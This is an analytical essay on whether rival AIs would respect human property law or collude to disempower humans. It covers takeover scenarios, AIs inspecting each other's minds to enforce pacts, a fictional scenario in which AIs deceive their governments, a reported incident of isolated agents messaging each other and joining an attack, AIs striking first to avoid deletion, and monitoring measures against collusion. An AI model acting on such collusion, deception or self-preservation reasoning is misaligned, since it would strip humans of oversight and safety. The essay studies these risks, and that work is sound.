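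Assadi gives a reason to think that respect for private wealth is probably not an inborn human value that AIs would lack. People lived in hunter-gatherer groups for most of their history, and in many such groups a successful hunter has to share his kill. The others ridicule or shun him if he refuses, and sometimes kill him. Yet these groups are enforcing a rule, and the readiness to do that may well be inborn. In experiments that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, many people gave up some of their own money to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. An AI without that impulse would help a robbed human only if it expected other AIs to punish it for not helping, and they would punish it only if they expected to be punished themselves for failing to do so.

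## Whether AIs could agree on rules that leave humans out

Even if AIs need law as badly as Hanson thinks, their law could exclude humans, just as human law excludes hens. In that case, the fear of being the next victim, which Grace and Assadi rely on, would not restrain any AI, because each would know that the law protected it.

Whether AIs would adopt a rule that leaves humans out depends on how hard it is to agree on one and whether they would trust it not to change later.

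### Four scenarios

An online discussion of Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences produced some concrete versions of the objection. One participant thought a slow takeoff might save humans, because AIs would develop under human law and settle into forms of cooperation that people could still take part in. Another replied with four scenarios, each beginning with many AIs working in a thriving economy under human law. The AIs have their own goals, and each would like to get rid of anyone who wants something different, but they behave well because they would lose a fight with humans.

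In one scenario, a single AI takes over by inventing and using a technology that kills all humans and destroys all rival AIs. In another, the technology can kill humans but can't destroy the rivals, and the inventor kills the humans and goes on trading or competing with the other AIs.

In the third scenario, the technology could kill everyone, but the inventor has bound itself in advance not to use such weapons against certain parties. The promise covers only parties that can read the inventor's code to confirm that the promise is real, and that have made the same promise in a form the inventor can check. Other AIs might meet these conditions, but humans could not.

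In the last scenario, which needs no new technology, the AIs together become stronger than humanity and agree to side with similarly smart agents against weaker ones. The participant did not think it would matter if the AIs had first spent eight years under human law. If they found a legal system useful, they could negotiate a new one that took effect once the humans were dead.

The first participant objected that this sounded like a fast takeoff, and that common law is hard to change even when individuals would prefer something else. The reply was that a deadly technology does not require a sudden jump in intelligence, since humans invented nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge, without any recent change to their brains. This answers the objection about speed but not the one about changing the law.

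Agreeing on the new law beforehand would help the AIs by reducing both the damage to confidence and the fear of later seizures in the worked example above. But they would also have to agree on who got what, which would mean dividing most of the world in one negotiation, and in secret if anyone could still punish them. The inventor in the second scenario makes no such agreement. The other AIs would then face a rival that had just killed eight billion people without consulting them, and they might well fight over the enormous amount of property left without an owner.

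A pact against weaker agents also has to define who counts as weak. Once the humans were gone, the weakest AIs in the pact would be the weakest agents left, and they could foresee this. An AI too simple to read the inventor's code in the third scenario would be as unprotected as a human. So a rule that excludes the less able threatens some of the AIs that are supposed to accept it. None of them would face this threat under a rule that excluded humans for being human.

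### How AIs might come to trust each other

All but the first two scenarios require AIs to believe each other's promises. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds to check whether a partner plans to steal. If their minds were too tangled to read, they could redesign themselves to be readable. This might take a lot of work, but many new deals become possible once nobody can break an agreement. AIs could also jointly oversee the building of another AI that they all trusted to represent their interests.

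Two AIs might agree to divide everything between themselves because a war over it could leave both worse off. Suppose each values the whole at 100, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Fighting would then give the stronger AI 48 on average and the weaker 32. If they care only about average results, both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger between 48 and 68. They could carry out such a deal by building a successor that pursues both sets of goals, weighted 60 to 40, and handing over all their resources to it. Neither would then have the means to break the agreement.

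A third party that could neither win the war nor make it more destructive would expect to gain nothing from fighting, so the AIs could leave its interests out of the successor's goals without losing anything. Humans might be in that position. They would also be poor partners in building the successor. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could neither propose a trustworthy design of their own nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. An AI that knew how to check designs could teach people, but as Thane Ruthenis points out in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, it would gain little by adding another party to share with.

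Some people think superintelligences could even reach a deal without communicating. Ruthenis explains this idea from decision theory as follows. Better reasoners make fewer mistakes, so they reason more alike, and each can predict the others by working out what it would do itself. If all of them would gain by conspiring against humans and sharing the proceeds honestly, each can conclude that the others will do so too. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi when the police question them separately. A third suspect, whom neither knows well, tells a different story and looks like the liar, although the other two had nothing against him.

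AIs that conspire must agree on how to divide the gains, unlike suspects agreeing on an alibi, who only need their stories to match. In the war example, any division from 48 to 68 is better for both AIs than fighting, and they may not be able to settle on one through good reasoning alone. They may also have different information about who is stronger.

### An alliance without special tools

Ruthenis finds these methods plausible but unnecessary. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit a country together, and colonizers from hostile nations have cooperated against the people they colonized. In his view, this happens because the powerful can communicate with each other faster and more fully than they can with the weak, or than the weak can with each other. The powerful therefore negotiate with each other more often, and each meeting gives them another chance to protect their interests.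 The terms gradually shift in their favour, even if they have no loyalty to each other.

The earlier story of a leader who fails to play off two industrial nations is a version of his. In the original, a member of a pre-industrial tribe offers to lead one nation's rivals into a trap, and that nation takes the offer seriously because it is a good one. But the nation meets its rivals many times before it next meets the tribe. In one of those meetings, it tries to win a minor point by hinting at the tribe's hostility, which makes the rivals more suspicious and the trap less likely to work. After a few more hints, the rivals know enough to make a better offer of their own, and the tribe loses even though nobody set out to betray it.

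This argument is more convincing than the one from decision theory, because it assumes only that AIs communicate better with each other than with people. Bayesian Investor expects them to. AIs could send each other their internal representations of a messy concept instead of reducing it to a word. They could also agree within seconds on a price for permission to use a picture, a negotiation that can take people so long that they give up.

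Good communication does not guarantee agreement. In July 1914, the governments of Europe went to war even though they had exchanged telegrams day and night, and the German and Russian emperors, who were relatives, had written to each other in English. Their failure to agree did not help the small countries between them either, since Germany invaded Belgium within days.

### What could stop the AIs agreeing

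In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi describes two obstacles from bargaining theory that can keep even perfectly rational parties from reaching an agreement. One is private information. In the example above, suppose each AI privately believes that it has a 65 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 52 from a war, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. An AI with a secret weapon could correct its rival's estimate by revealing the weapon, but the rival would want details, which might help it build a defence.

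The other obstacle to such an agreement is the commitment problem that put buffer states at risk. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year cannot easily make a credible promise not to use its advantage then.

If AIs could read each other's minds, that would solve both problems. Assadi doubts that this would work well, because neural networks are more like brains than like formally verifiable software, and they are opaque even to themselves. Showing another AI the learned numbers that make up a network might reveal something, but perhaps not enough. Bayesian Investor adds that an AI's values may not be an explicit function that it could merge with another's. An AI might also lie about which code and data it was running, for instance by presenting an honest copy for inspection while a dishonest one ran elsewhere.

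A jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, would have similar weaknesses. One builder might hide a flaw in it that a less capable builder could not find. Weaker AIs could therefore have much the same difficulty with stronger AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to have with all AIs.

AIs might eventually redesign their minds to be transparent. But an AI that did this would need to be sure that the new version kept its goals, a problem similar to the one human developers have not solved. Ruthenis assumes that superintelligences will solve it. Even if he is right, they might do so only years after they become able to rob humans. Until then, they would have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, and Assadi expects property law to keep restraining them during that time.

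However, AIs could harm humans without agreeing on much. AIs that could never merge their goals might still manage a joint seizure, much as rival empires joined forces in China. If they could not agree on anything, they might go to war and destroy what people need. The argument that law would protect humans works best when AIs trust each other enough to maintain a legal system but not enough to replace it safely.

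People could try to make collusion harder. Bayesian Investor summarizes Drexler as advising people to put the same problem to several different AIs and have others criticize the answers, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. Developers could also run fixed copies that keep no memory of earlier tasks, which would make it hard for them to keep a deal, and give each copy only the information it needs. Bayesian Investor gives these ideas a 50 percent chance of giving people enough time to find a more stable solution, but doubts that typical developers will bother with them unless collusion becomes a widespread concern.

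Barriers meant to stop AI systems from communicating can fail. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But those agents came from one developer, were working in the same evaluation, and had no opposing goals, so their cooperation is weak evidence about what rivals would do.

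### Where the law might stop

Existing property rights are a *focal point*, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. AIs that wanted to abandon these rights would need a different focal point. Assadi considers three alternatives, in which property rights belong to a single superintelligence, to entities that coordinate exceptionally well, or to AIs simply because they are AIs.

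A single superintelligence could ignore everyone else's rights only if it had become far more capable than everyone else, which would probably take a very fast takeoff. Assadi frames this in terms of *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in the software supplies more than enough research to produce the next one, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress fizzles out. He thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it. But AI developers have also been adding chips and data, and neither could grow fast enough to keep up during such an acceleration. He therefore puts the chance of one at 5 to 10 percent, while Kokotajlo's baseline scenario has one in 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, the rivalry might not last long enough for any of these rules to matter.

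Limiting rights to good coordinators would be difficult if AIs varied widely in skill. Any cut-off would make enemies of the AIs just below it and worry those just above. Assadi also observes that organizations of very different sophistication usually respect each other's property. Amazon, for example, respects the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach. But both are subject to a government stronger than either. The comparison is reassuring for humans only if a similarly strong authority governs the AIs, or if the AIs collectively act as that authority, which is the point in dispute.

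The remaining line, between AIs and humans, seems the most dangerous because any AI can tell where it is and no AI could later end up on the human side. Even becoming obsolete, which Assadi thinks AIs should fear, would not put an AI on that side.

Clear lines between groups have allowed people to take one group's property without alarming everyone else. In 1942, the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, to leave the West Coast. Many had to sell farms and shops for a fraction of their value. Other Americans went on buying farms and shops, presumably because they did not expect to be next. The victims owned a tiny part of the country's wealth, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if AIs seized most of the world.

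Assadi asks why AIs would side with each other against humans, since most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war and each side in a conflict could include both AIs and humans. A reader of Ruthenis's essay expected the AIs that cared somewhat about humanity to form one coalition and the rest another. But Assadi grants that people could make the division between AIs and humans more obvious by denying AIs any rights. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate killing, as in 1804, when Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the massacre of the remaining French.

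Grace had already warned against a clean dividing line between humans and AIs. Given that line, an AI that attacked humans could expect the other AIs to take its side, so it would need to do less of the risky organizing that might expose a plot. The AIs would also be less afraid of what would follow a seizure, because one that stopped at such an obvious boundary would look like a special case. She therefore hopes for a great variety of AIs and human-AI combinations, with trade and friendship across the boundary. She thinks it would be terrible to give humans and AIs separate laws or legal systems from the start.

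Her advice is hard to follow now, since AIs cannot own property in their own name and all humans can. It is also hard to reconcile with Drexler's precautions, which involve keeping AIs apart and monitoring them in ways that few people would accept for themselves. Mixing humans and AIs in the same companies would not hide which owners were human.

### Whether today's models favour each other

Language models already treat human and AI writing differently. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models describe 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that people had already described. The models then chose between the human and AI versions, for example by recommending one of two products. They were given each pair in both orders and were not told who had written which version. Thirteen human judges also chose between the human texts and those by two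 of the models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI's text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The models may simply have recognized better writing, so the comparison with human judges matters. People also liked GPT-4's texts about papers and films, though less than the models did. The large gap was for products. Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. Bad human writing probably doesn't explain the gap for products. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human texts came from real shops, which often hire professionals to write them.

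The models could have been favouring their own writing or AI writing in general. To distinguish the two, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. After allowing for how often the other models chose each model's writing, and how often each model chose AI writing, he found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. A preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AIs describe brands, so the answer matters to his business. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

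So models from competing companies favor AI-written prose in a way that people do not. If AIs did most of the buying and kept preferring AI sellers, this could shut humans out of business without any agreement among AIs. But favoring AI-written prose is not the same as loyalty to other AIs, and a person can get around the preference by having an AI write the advertisement.

Experiments that tell models whether they are dealing with AIs or humans come closer to testing whether models treat the two differently. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AIs, and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as humans.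 The difference between the human and unlabeled rates was not significant.

The models resisted other groups more than they resisted humans. The rate fell to 6.9 percent when the wrong answer came from a different family of models, and to 4.2 percent when it came from a group distinguished only by a colour. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to humans, or that the models assumed the unlabelled participants were human.

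In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points. Agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of AIs. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether that was true.

These results suggest that models readily take sides along whatever division a prompt describes, including divisions between AIs. Current models seem to treat humans as a partial exception, probably because of their training. This gives some support to Assadi's view that the sides will not inevitably be AIs and humans. But the results offer little reassurance about misaligned AIs, which might not keep the exception, and none of the models had anything to gain by excluding people.

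### A scenario with a deal

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) combines many of these ideas in a fictional account of how rival AIs might negotiate. The project is a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. The story's three main AIs are Agent-4, built by an American company, Deep-2, from China, and Elara-3, built by another American company. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are misaligned, while Elara-3 has the goals its makers intended.

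Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with Deep-2's predecessor. They combine thousands of copies of both into one organization, so that each depends on the other. After the United States shuts Agent-4 down, it spreads to other countries by offering to help their governments. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of weapons, but they estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They secretly contact Elara-3 and propose dividing the universe.

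Under the deal, Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Humans keep Earth. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Because this takes time, governments must first shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, while the other two tell their host governments only about an arms-control treaty. The AIs are not entirely confident that Consensus-1 will have the goals they tried to give it.

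The agreement holds, and humans settle their quarter of space under a world government led by the United States. China's rulers, whose own AI had deceived them about the deal, lose power. The scenario's author considers it equally plausible that the agreement would collapse, in which case the misaligned AIs would try to take over and a world war would follow. He chose the ending in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. In a comment on the scenario, Kokotajlo says he finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic.

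Humans do well because Elara-3 is on their side. The author argues that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will build such an AI, but he admits he is more optimistic about this than the rest of his team. If Elara-3 had also been misaligned, the three AIs could have made the same kind of deal and built the same kind of enforcer, and none of them would have had a reason to ask for Earth on humans' behalf.

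## Human institutions as neutral ground between rivals

Building an enforcer like Consensus-1 takes time, and every AI that relies on it has to trust the others that helped build it. Rival AIs could avoid both problems by keeping the courts, property registers and governments that people already run. An AI might have no respect for a human court and still prefer it to a court that another AI controlled. The court would then be *neutral ground*, an institution that rivals leave alone because each prefers this to letting a rival control it.

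Nobody seems to have worked out this reply in a paper, but it appears in forum threads about AI takeover and AI rights. One commenter argued that an AI considering joining others against humanity should fear its new partners more than it fears people. It could accept "a legitimate stake in a system thousands of years in development", or gamble on an untested order run by AIs that had just proved ruthless. A participant in another thread expected AIs to keep their property system open to as many users as possible, and thought they would struggle to move from today's system to one without humans.

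Two other sources make related arguments. *tales of takeover in ccf world*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes rights as a focal point for a coalition of groups that each want to keep their own rights, which makes it hard for the US government to revoke only Native Americans' rights. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes replacing human control of AIs with a contract that benefits both sides. But people and AIs would still have to negotiate this contract, while courts and land registers already exist.

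Rival AIs that used human institutions as neutral ground would have a direct reason to protect those institutions, but only an indirect reason to protect people. A court needs perhaps a few thousand judges and clerks, and the AIs could keep them comfortable without doing anything for the other eight billion people. How much everyone else would gain depends on what the AIs wanted the institution to do, such as record who owns what, judge disputes, or give approval that people would obey.

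### A settled record of who owns what

If two AIs disagree about who owns a data centre, checking a registry would take far fewer resources than fighting. Assadi, who treats property rights as a focal point, says in *The case for AI property rights* that they can work even between parties that share no values, do not trade and are very unequal in strength. A registry run by one of the rivals would be less useful because that AI could change the entries. Each AI would therefore have a reason to help pay for a human registry and to object if another AI put pressure on the registrars.

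But anyone can copy a record. Once every AI had its own copy of the world's land and company registers, they would need the human office only to add new entries, and a shared ledger that all of them could check might do that just as well. The AIs could also agree to delete the human owners from the records. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the idea that AIs would keep honouring human titles as a "joint hallucination" about who controls the Earth.

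AIs that removed the human owners could cast doubt on their own titles. An AI that bought its factory from a person owns it only because that person had the right to sell it. But conquerors have replaced owners while keeping a chain of title. After 1066, William the Conqueror gave the estates of English landowners to his followers, who often claimed exactly what a particular Englishman had held before them. His Domesday survey of 1086 listed the holders of each estate before and after the conquest, and by then hardly any of the great English landowners still held their land.

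*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that each AI agent have an identifier tied to a legal entity with people behind it, and that agents customarily refuse to deal with any agent that lacks one. Human registration would then be harder to do without, because an AI's trading partners would insist on it, much as a shopkeeper accepts money because other shopkeepers do. The custom would be strong while companies with human owners held most of what AIs wanted to buy. It would weaken if a large group of AIs could supply each other and found human oversight slow.

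### A judge no rival controls

Two AIs in a contract dispute both want to win, but each may prefer an outsider's ruling to a fight. A human judge is attractive because she doesn't compete with them. She has no use for ten thousand computer chips, and what she learns from the case won't make her more powerful.

She may also not understand what the case is about. In one forum debate, a participant imagined two AIs that agree on everything people can check within three months but disagree about what an action will lead to in five years, and asked how people could know which to believe. Others answered that AIs would acquire reputations, and that two AIs that predict different results in five years probably also disagree about something that would happen sooner. Those answers might help people judge forecasts, but they would help less in deciding whether one AI had sabotaged another's software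 by a method that no human understands.

A judge can still be useful to two rival AIs even if either can deceive her. If they are equally good at deceiving her, her mistakes will hurt both about equally and will roughly cancel out over many cases. The damage comes from the violations she misses. Suppose an AI gains 10 by breaking a contract and is fined 30 if the court recognizes the breach. If the court recognizes half of all breaches, the average fine is 15 per breach, so the AI loses by breaking contracts. If the court recognizes only a quarter, the average fine is 7.5, so the AI gains. The court could deter breaches again by raising the fine to 50, but a court that misses most breaches will probably also punish some innocent parties, and the higher fine would hurt them more.

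If one AI is much better at deception than its rival, it will tend to win in court whether or not it is in the right, and the rival will have no reason to go to court. So a human judge suits AIs that are closely matched and whose disputes people can still mostly follow.

The reply is that changing judges is risky. An AI may lose some of its cases before a confused judge, but it could lose everything if a rival had secretly rigged the new one. That risk remains even if the new judge is a jointly built AI like Consensus-1, so a cautious AI could reasonably put up with a mediocre human court for years.

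But the risk should shrink with experience. AIs could let a new judge decide small disputes first and compare its rulings with those of the human court. A rigged judge might rule fairly until a large case, so a trial period would not remove all doubt, but the human court would no longer be the only one with a record. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes how AIs could gradually acquire their own institutions. They might begin with strikes, then jointly fund research, make decisions by online poll, and eventually fund a police force to protect AIs from people and from each other. AIs that had done all this would have a tested alternative to human courts.

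A court also needs someone to enforce its rulings. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that if AI agents enforce the law, the companies or governments that control the agents can decide which laws to enforce, and that if people lose control of the agents, the agents may decide for themselves. Rival AIs might all enforce a human court's rulings on one another because each wanted the others to obey them. They would have less reason to enforce a ruling that favoured a human over an AI, so a court that was neutral between AIs could still do little to help people.

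### Approval that people obey

An AI that seized a power station would have to guard it and might lose the engineers who run it, whereas with the government's permission it could expect them to come to work as usual. This is the practical value of *legitimacy*, the general acceptance that someone has the right to rule, own or judge. While people still run armies, power grids and factories, AIs would offer governments something in return for their approval. Each AI would also have a reason to stop a rival from capturing a government, since the rival would then have that government's approval to itself.

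Machines that could run power stations and factories would end most of this need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a simple model of how much influence people would have left. It measures that influence as the fraction of AI's full output that would be lost without human cooperation, plus the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same output. If AI does not care about people, they can remain better off than they were before AI only if this sum exceeds the share of the world's resources that this would take.

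For example, suppose people need 10 percent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. The AIs would lose 6 percent of their output without people's help, and people could destroy another 3 percent. The total is 9 percent, which is less than people need. If a neutral human court were worth another 2 percent to the AIs, the total would be 11 percent, and an arrangement that left people better off than before AI would become possible, though the AIs might still bargain them down to less. Mohseni expects both the value of people's help and the damage they could do to shrink as AI becomes more capable, so a useful court would delay people's loss of influence but might not prevent it.

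Mohseni also shows that people gain little from being needed if they are easy to replace. When AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut each other until each receives only what it would have had without a deal. Approval has this problem because the world has nearly 200 governments, and an AI that needs somewhere to put a chip factory can ask many of them. One refusal may hardly hinder it. Approval is worth most when a single authority can grant or refuse it on behalf of nearly everyone.

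### Five institutions that rivals kept

In several historical cases, rivals kept an institution that could no longer defend itself or had never been strong. These cases can test the reasoning but cannot prove anything about AIs, because everyone involved was human and understood what a king, a pope or a treaty was. Goldstein thinks peace among humans depends on a fragile web of such shared institutions, which may not extend to AIs.

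| Institution | How long it lasted | Who ended it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| The later Zhou kings of China | About 450 years, from a crushing defeat in 707 BCE to 256 BCE | The state of Qin, which had grown too strong to need them and which Zhou had joined an alliance against |
| The Mughal emperor under the East India Company | 92 years, from 1765 to 1857 | The British, after rebels made him their figurehead |
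| The pope's line between Spain and Portugal | 13 months, from May 1493 to June 1494 | Spain and Portugal, which agreed on a different line |
| Belgian neutrality | 75 years, from 1839 to 1914 | Germany, which wanted a quick route into France |
| Swiss neutrality | More than 210 years, from 1815 to the present | Nobody so far |

The Zhou kings come closest to neutral ground as the forum commenters imagine it. After a lord defeated the king in 707 BCE, the kings could not make the lords obey, but the lords still sought titles from them. In 403 BCE the king recognized three families as lords after they had divided the large state of Jin among themselves.

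Later histories describe a debate at the court of Qin in 316 BCE. The minister Zhang Yi wanted to threaten the Zhou king and seize his treasures and registers. The general Sima Cuo answered that this would give Qin a bad name and unite the other states against it. Qin's ruler took the general's advice and instead conquered Shu, in the southwest. But Shu made Qin richer, and sixty years later Qin could take the royal lands without much fear of the other states. By then the king's titles had lost most of their value, because the stronger lords had begun to call themselves kings.

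The Mughal emperor Shah Alam had only a small army when the East India Company defeated him and his allies in 1764. The next year the Company obtained from him the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It could have collected them by force, but his grant gave it a legal claim that Indian rulers and European competitors would find harder to dispute. For the same reason, rivals wanted to control him. The Marathas, the strongest Indian power of the time, held Delhi and the emperor until the Company took both in 1803. The Company paid him a pension, and until 1835 it issued coins in a Mughal emperor's name.

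In 1857, Indian soldiers rebelled against the Company and proclaimed the last emperor, Bahadur Shah, their leader. He was 81 and had no army of his own, but his name still brought people to the rebel side. The British exiled him to Burma. The value of the emperor's approval had protected his family for nearly a century, but it made him a threat to the British once someone else could use it. An AI that had almost defeated its rivals might likewise remove a human government whose approval still influenced people.

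Portugal had not agreed to let the pope decide its dispute with Spain when he issued the bulls of 1493, though historians often describe them as arbitration. The pope, Alexander VI, came from Spain and owed its rulers favours. He drew a line through the Atlantic 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands and gave Spain the lands beyond it. Portugal, which had the stronger navy, negotiated with Spain directly, and the two moved the line to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. A later pope confirmed their treaty in 1506, which gave papal approval to terms the rivals had settled themselves.

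Spain and Portugal then found that nobody could tell where the line was. Both claimed the Spice Islands, on the far side of the world, and in 1524 a joint conference of experts failed to settle the dispute because it had no reliable way to measure longitude. Five years later Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim. AIs with a dispute that no human judge could follow might also settle it by one paying the other to give up its claim.

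Belgium and Switzerland were both buffer states whose neutrality the great powers had promised to respect. In 1870 Britain promised to fight France or Prussia if either invaded Belgium, and neither did. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, expecting to defeat France before British help could matter much. Britain kept its promise and went to war, but German troops killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians in the first months and occupied most of the country for four years.

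Switzerland had better defences. Its mountains would have made an invasion difficult, and it called up more than 400,000 soldiers in 1939. It was also useful to Germany, which sent freight through its Alpine tunnels and sold gold, some of it looted, for Swiss francs. But even a neutral country that keeps its territory can lose its place as a go-between. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia said the Swiss were no longer neutral and refused to let them represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

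The rivals' strength mattered in all five cases, and it usually changed slowly. Qin needed generations to outgrow its neighbours. If AIs can overtake one another within months, an institution that depends on a balance between them could last a much shorter time than the Zhou monarchy did.

### Institutions that survive without serving people

The Mughal emperor kept his throne and much the same legal position through the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed millions of people. A few years earlier, he had given the East India Company the right to tax them. The Company kept up its tax demands, and its governor, Warren Hastings, reported in 1772 that it had collected more in 1771 than before the famine. Rival AIs could similarly preserve a parliament or a supreme court for centuries while the people it was meant to serve grew poorer.

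*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without any AI planning it. People influence a government openly when they vote. They also influence it because it needs them to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and carry out its orders. Even a dictator has to worry about whether the police will obey. According to the paper, this second kind of influence may be more important than voting. Schools and voting rights spread partly because states wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers.

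AI could remove these needs one at a time. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens' education and health. AI police and soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and might predict and prevent protests. AIs might also draft new laws and interpret existing ones for politicians. People would still vote, and life might be safe and prosperous, but their votes would have less and less effect. In the worst case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford to live.

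Trying to solve the problem in one place can make it worse in another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would be better off at first, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

The same could happen to a court that rival AIs kept as neutral ground. The AIs would want it to be fair to AIs, and would pay for that. As their cases became more numerous and valuable than everyone else's, the court would have reason to suit its procedures and fees to the AIs, and people might find it too fast, expensive or complicated to use.

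Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, governments that live mostly off oil or similar income and need little from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Qatar's citizens have very little say in their government, though it treats them generously. But both governments still need people as officials, soldiers and police, so neither shows what would happen if a state needed nobody.

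*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is reassuring only if votes still change what governments do. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which they don't, because institutions bypass human judgement as too slow and expensive. Each time this happens, people lose some of the knowledge and standing they would need to object, until their authority is only formal.

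Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such stories show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, they include the feedback that makes things worse but none that would slow or reverse it. People who saw their influence disappearing might organize, strike or elect governments that banned the systems responsible. He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that it might fail, for example because of AI police or because companies use their growing wealth to shape public opinion. Those reasons apply mainly to the later stages. Early on, the people who object may include soldiers and engineers whose work is still essential.

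People can hand decisions to AIs without losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A parliament might let AIs draft all its laws and still be in charge if it could dismiss them and manage without them, or with others, while it found replacements. If dismissing them would leave the country without food within a week, parliament could not realistically use that power. The same test applies to a human court that AIs use to settle their disputes. People would have to be able to close it, or refuse to hear a case, in a way that would harm the AIs but that people could survive.

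Mohseni recommends making binding arrangements with AIs while people can still halt the move to more independent systems, because any later deal would reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. Rival AIs might accept a human veto over changes to the courts while people still controlled the AIs' electricity. But the veto would have to keep binding them after they became much better than people at finding ways around it.

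## Trade, property rights for AIs and what human wealth would buy

An AI that profits from dealing with people has a reason to leave them alive, even if no court could punish it for killing them. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, base a proposal on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which the *Virginia Law Review* published in 2026. They want the law to let AIs, even misaligned ones, make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Their aim is to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs can suffer.

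### A game between humans and AIs

Today a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI has goals of its own, the company will usually want to replace it with a more obedient model, and the police and courts would side with the company if the AI resisted. An AI that could plan ahead would expect this and might strike first.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game with two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

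| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. By attacking, the AIs get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans ignore them, and 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each.

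Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them. A peace treaty would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

A right not to be deleted might prevent conflict, but only with some payoffs. Suppose it makes humans treat an obedient AI better, which lowers their own payoff by 1,500. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, while humans get 3,500, which is still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, no such transfer could prevent conflict. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving it alone. They would also be tempted to withdraw a right that lowered their payoff so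 much.

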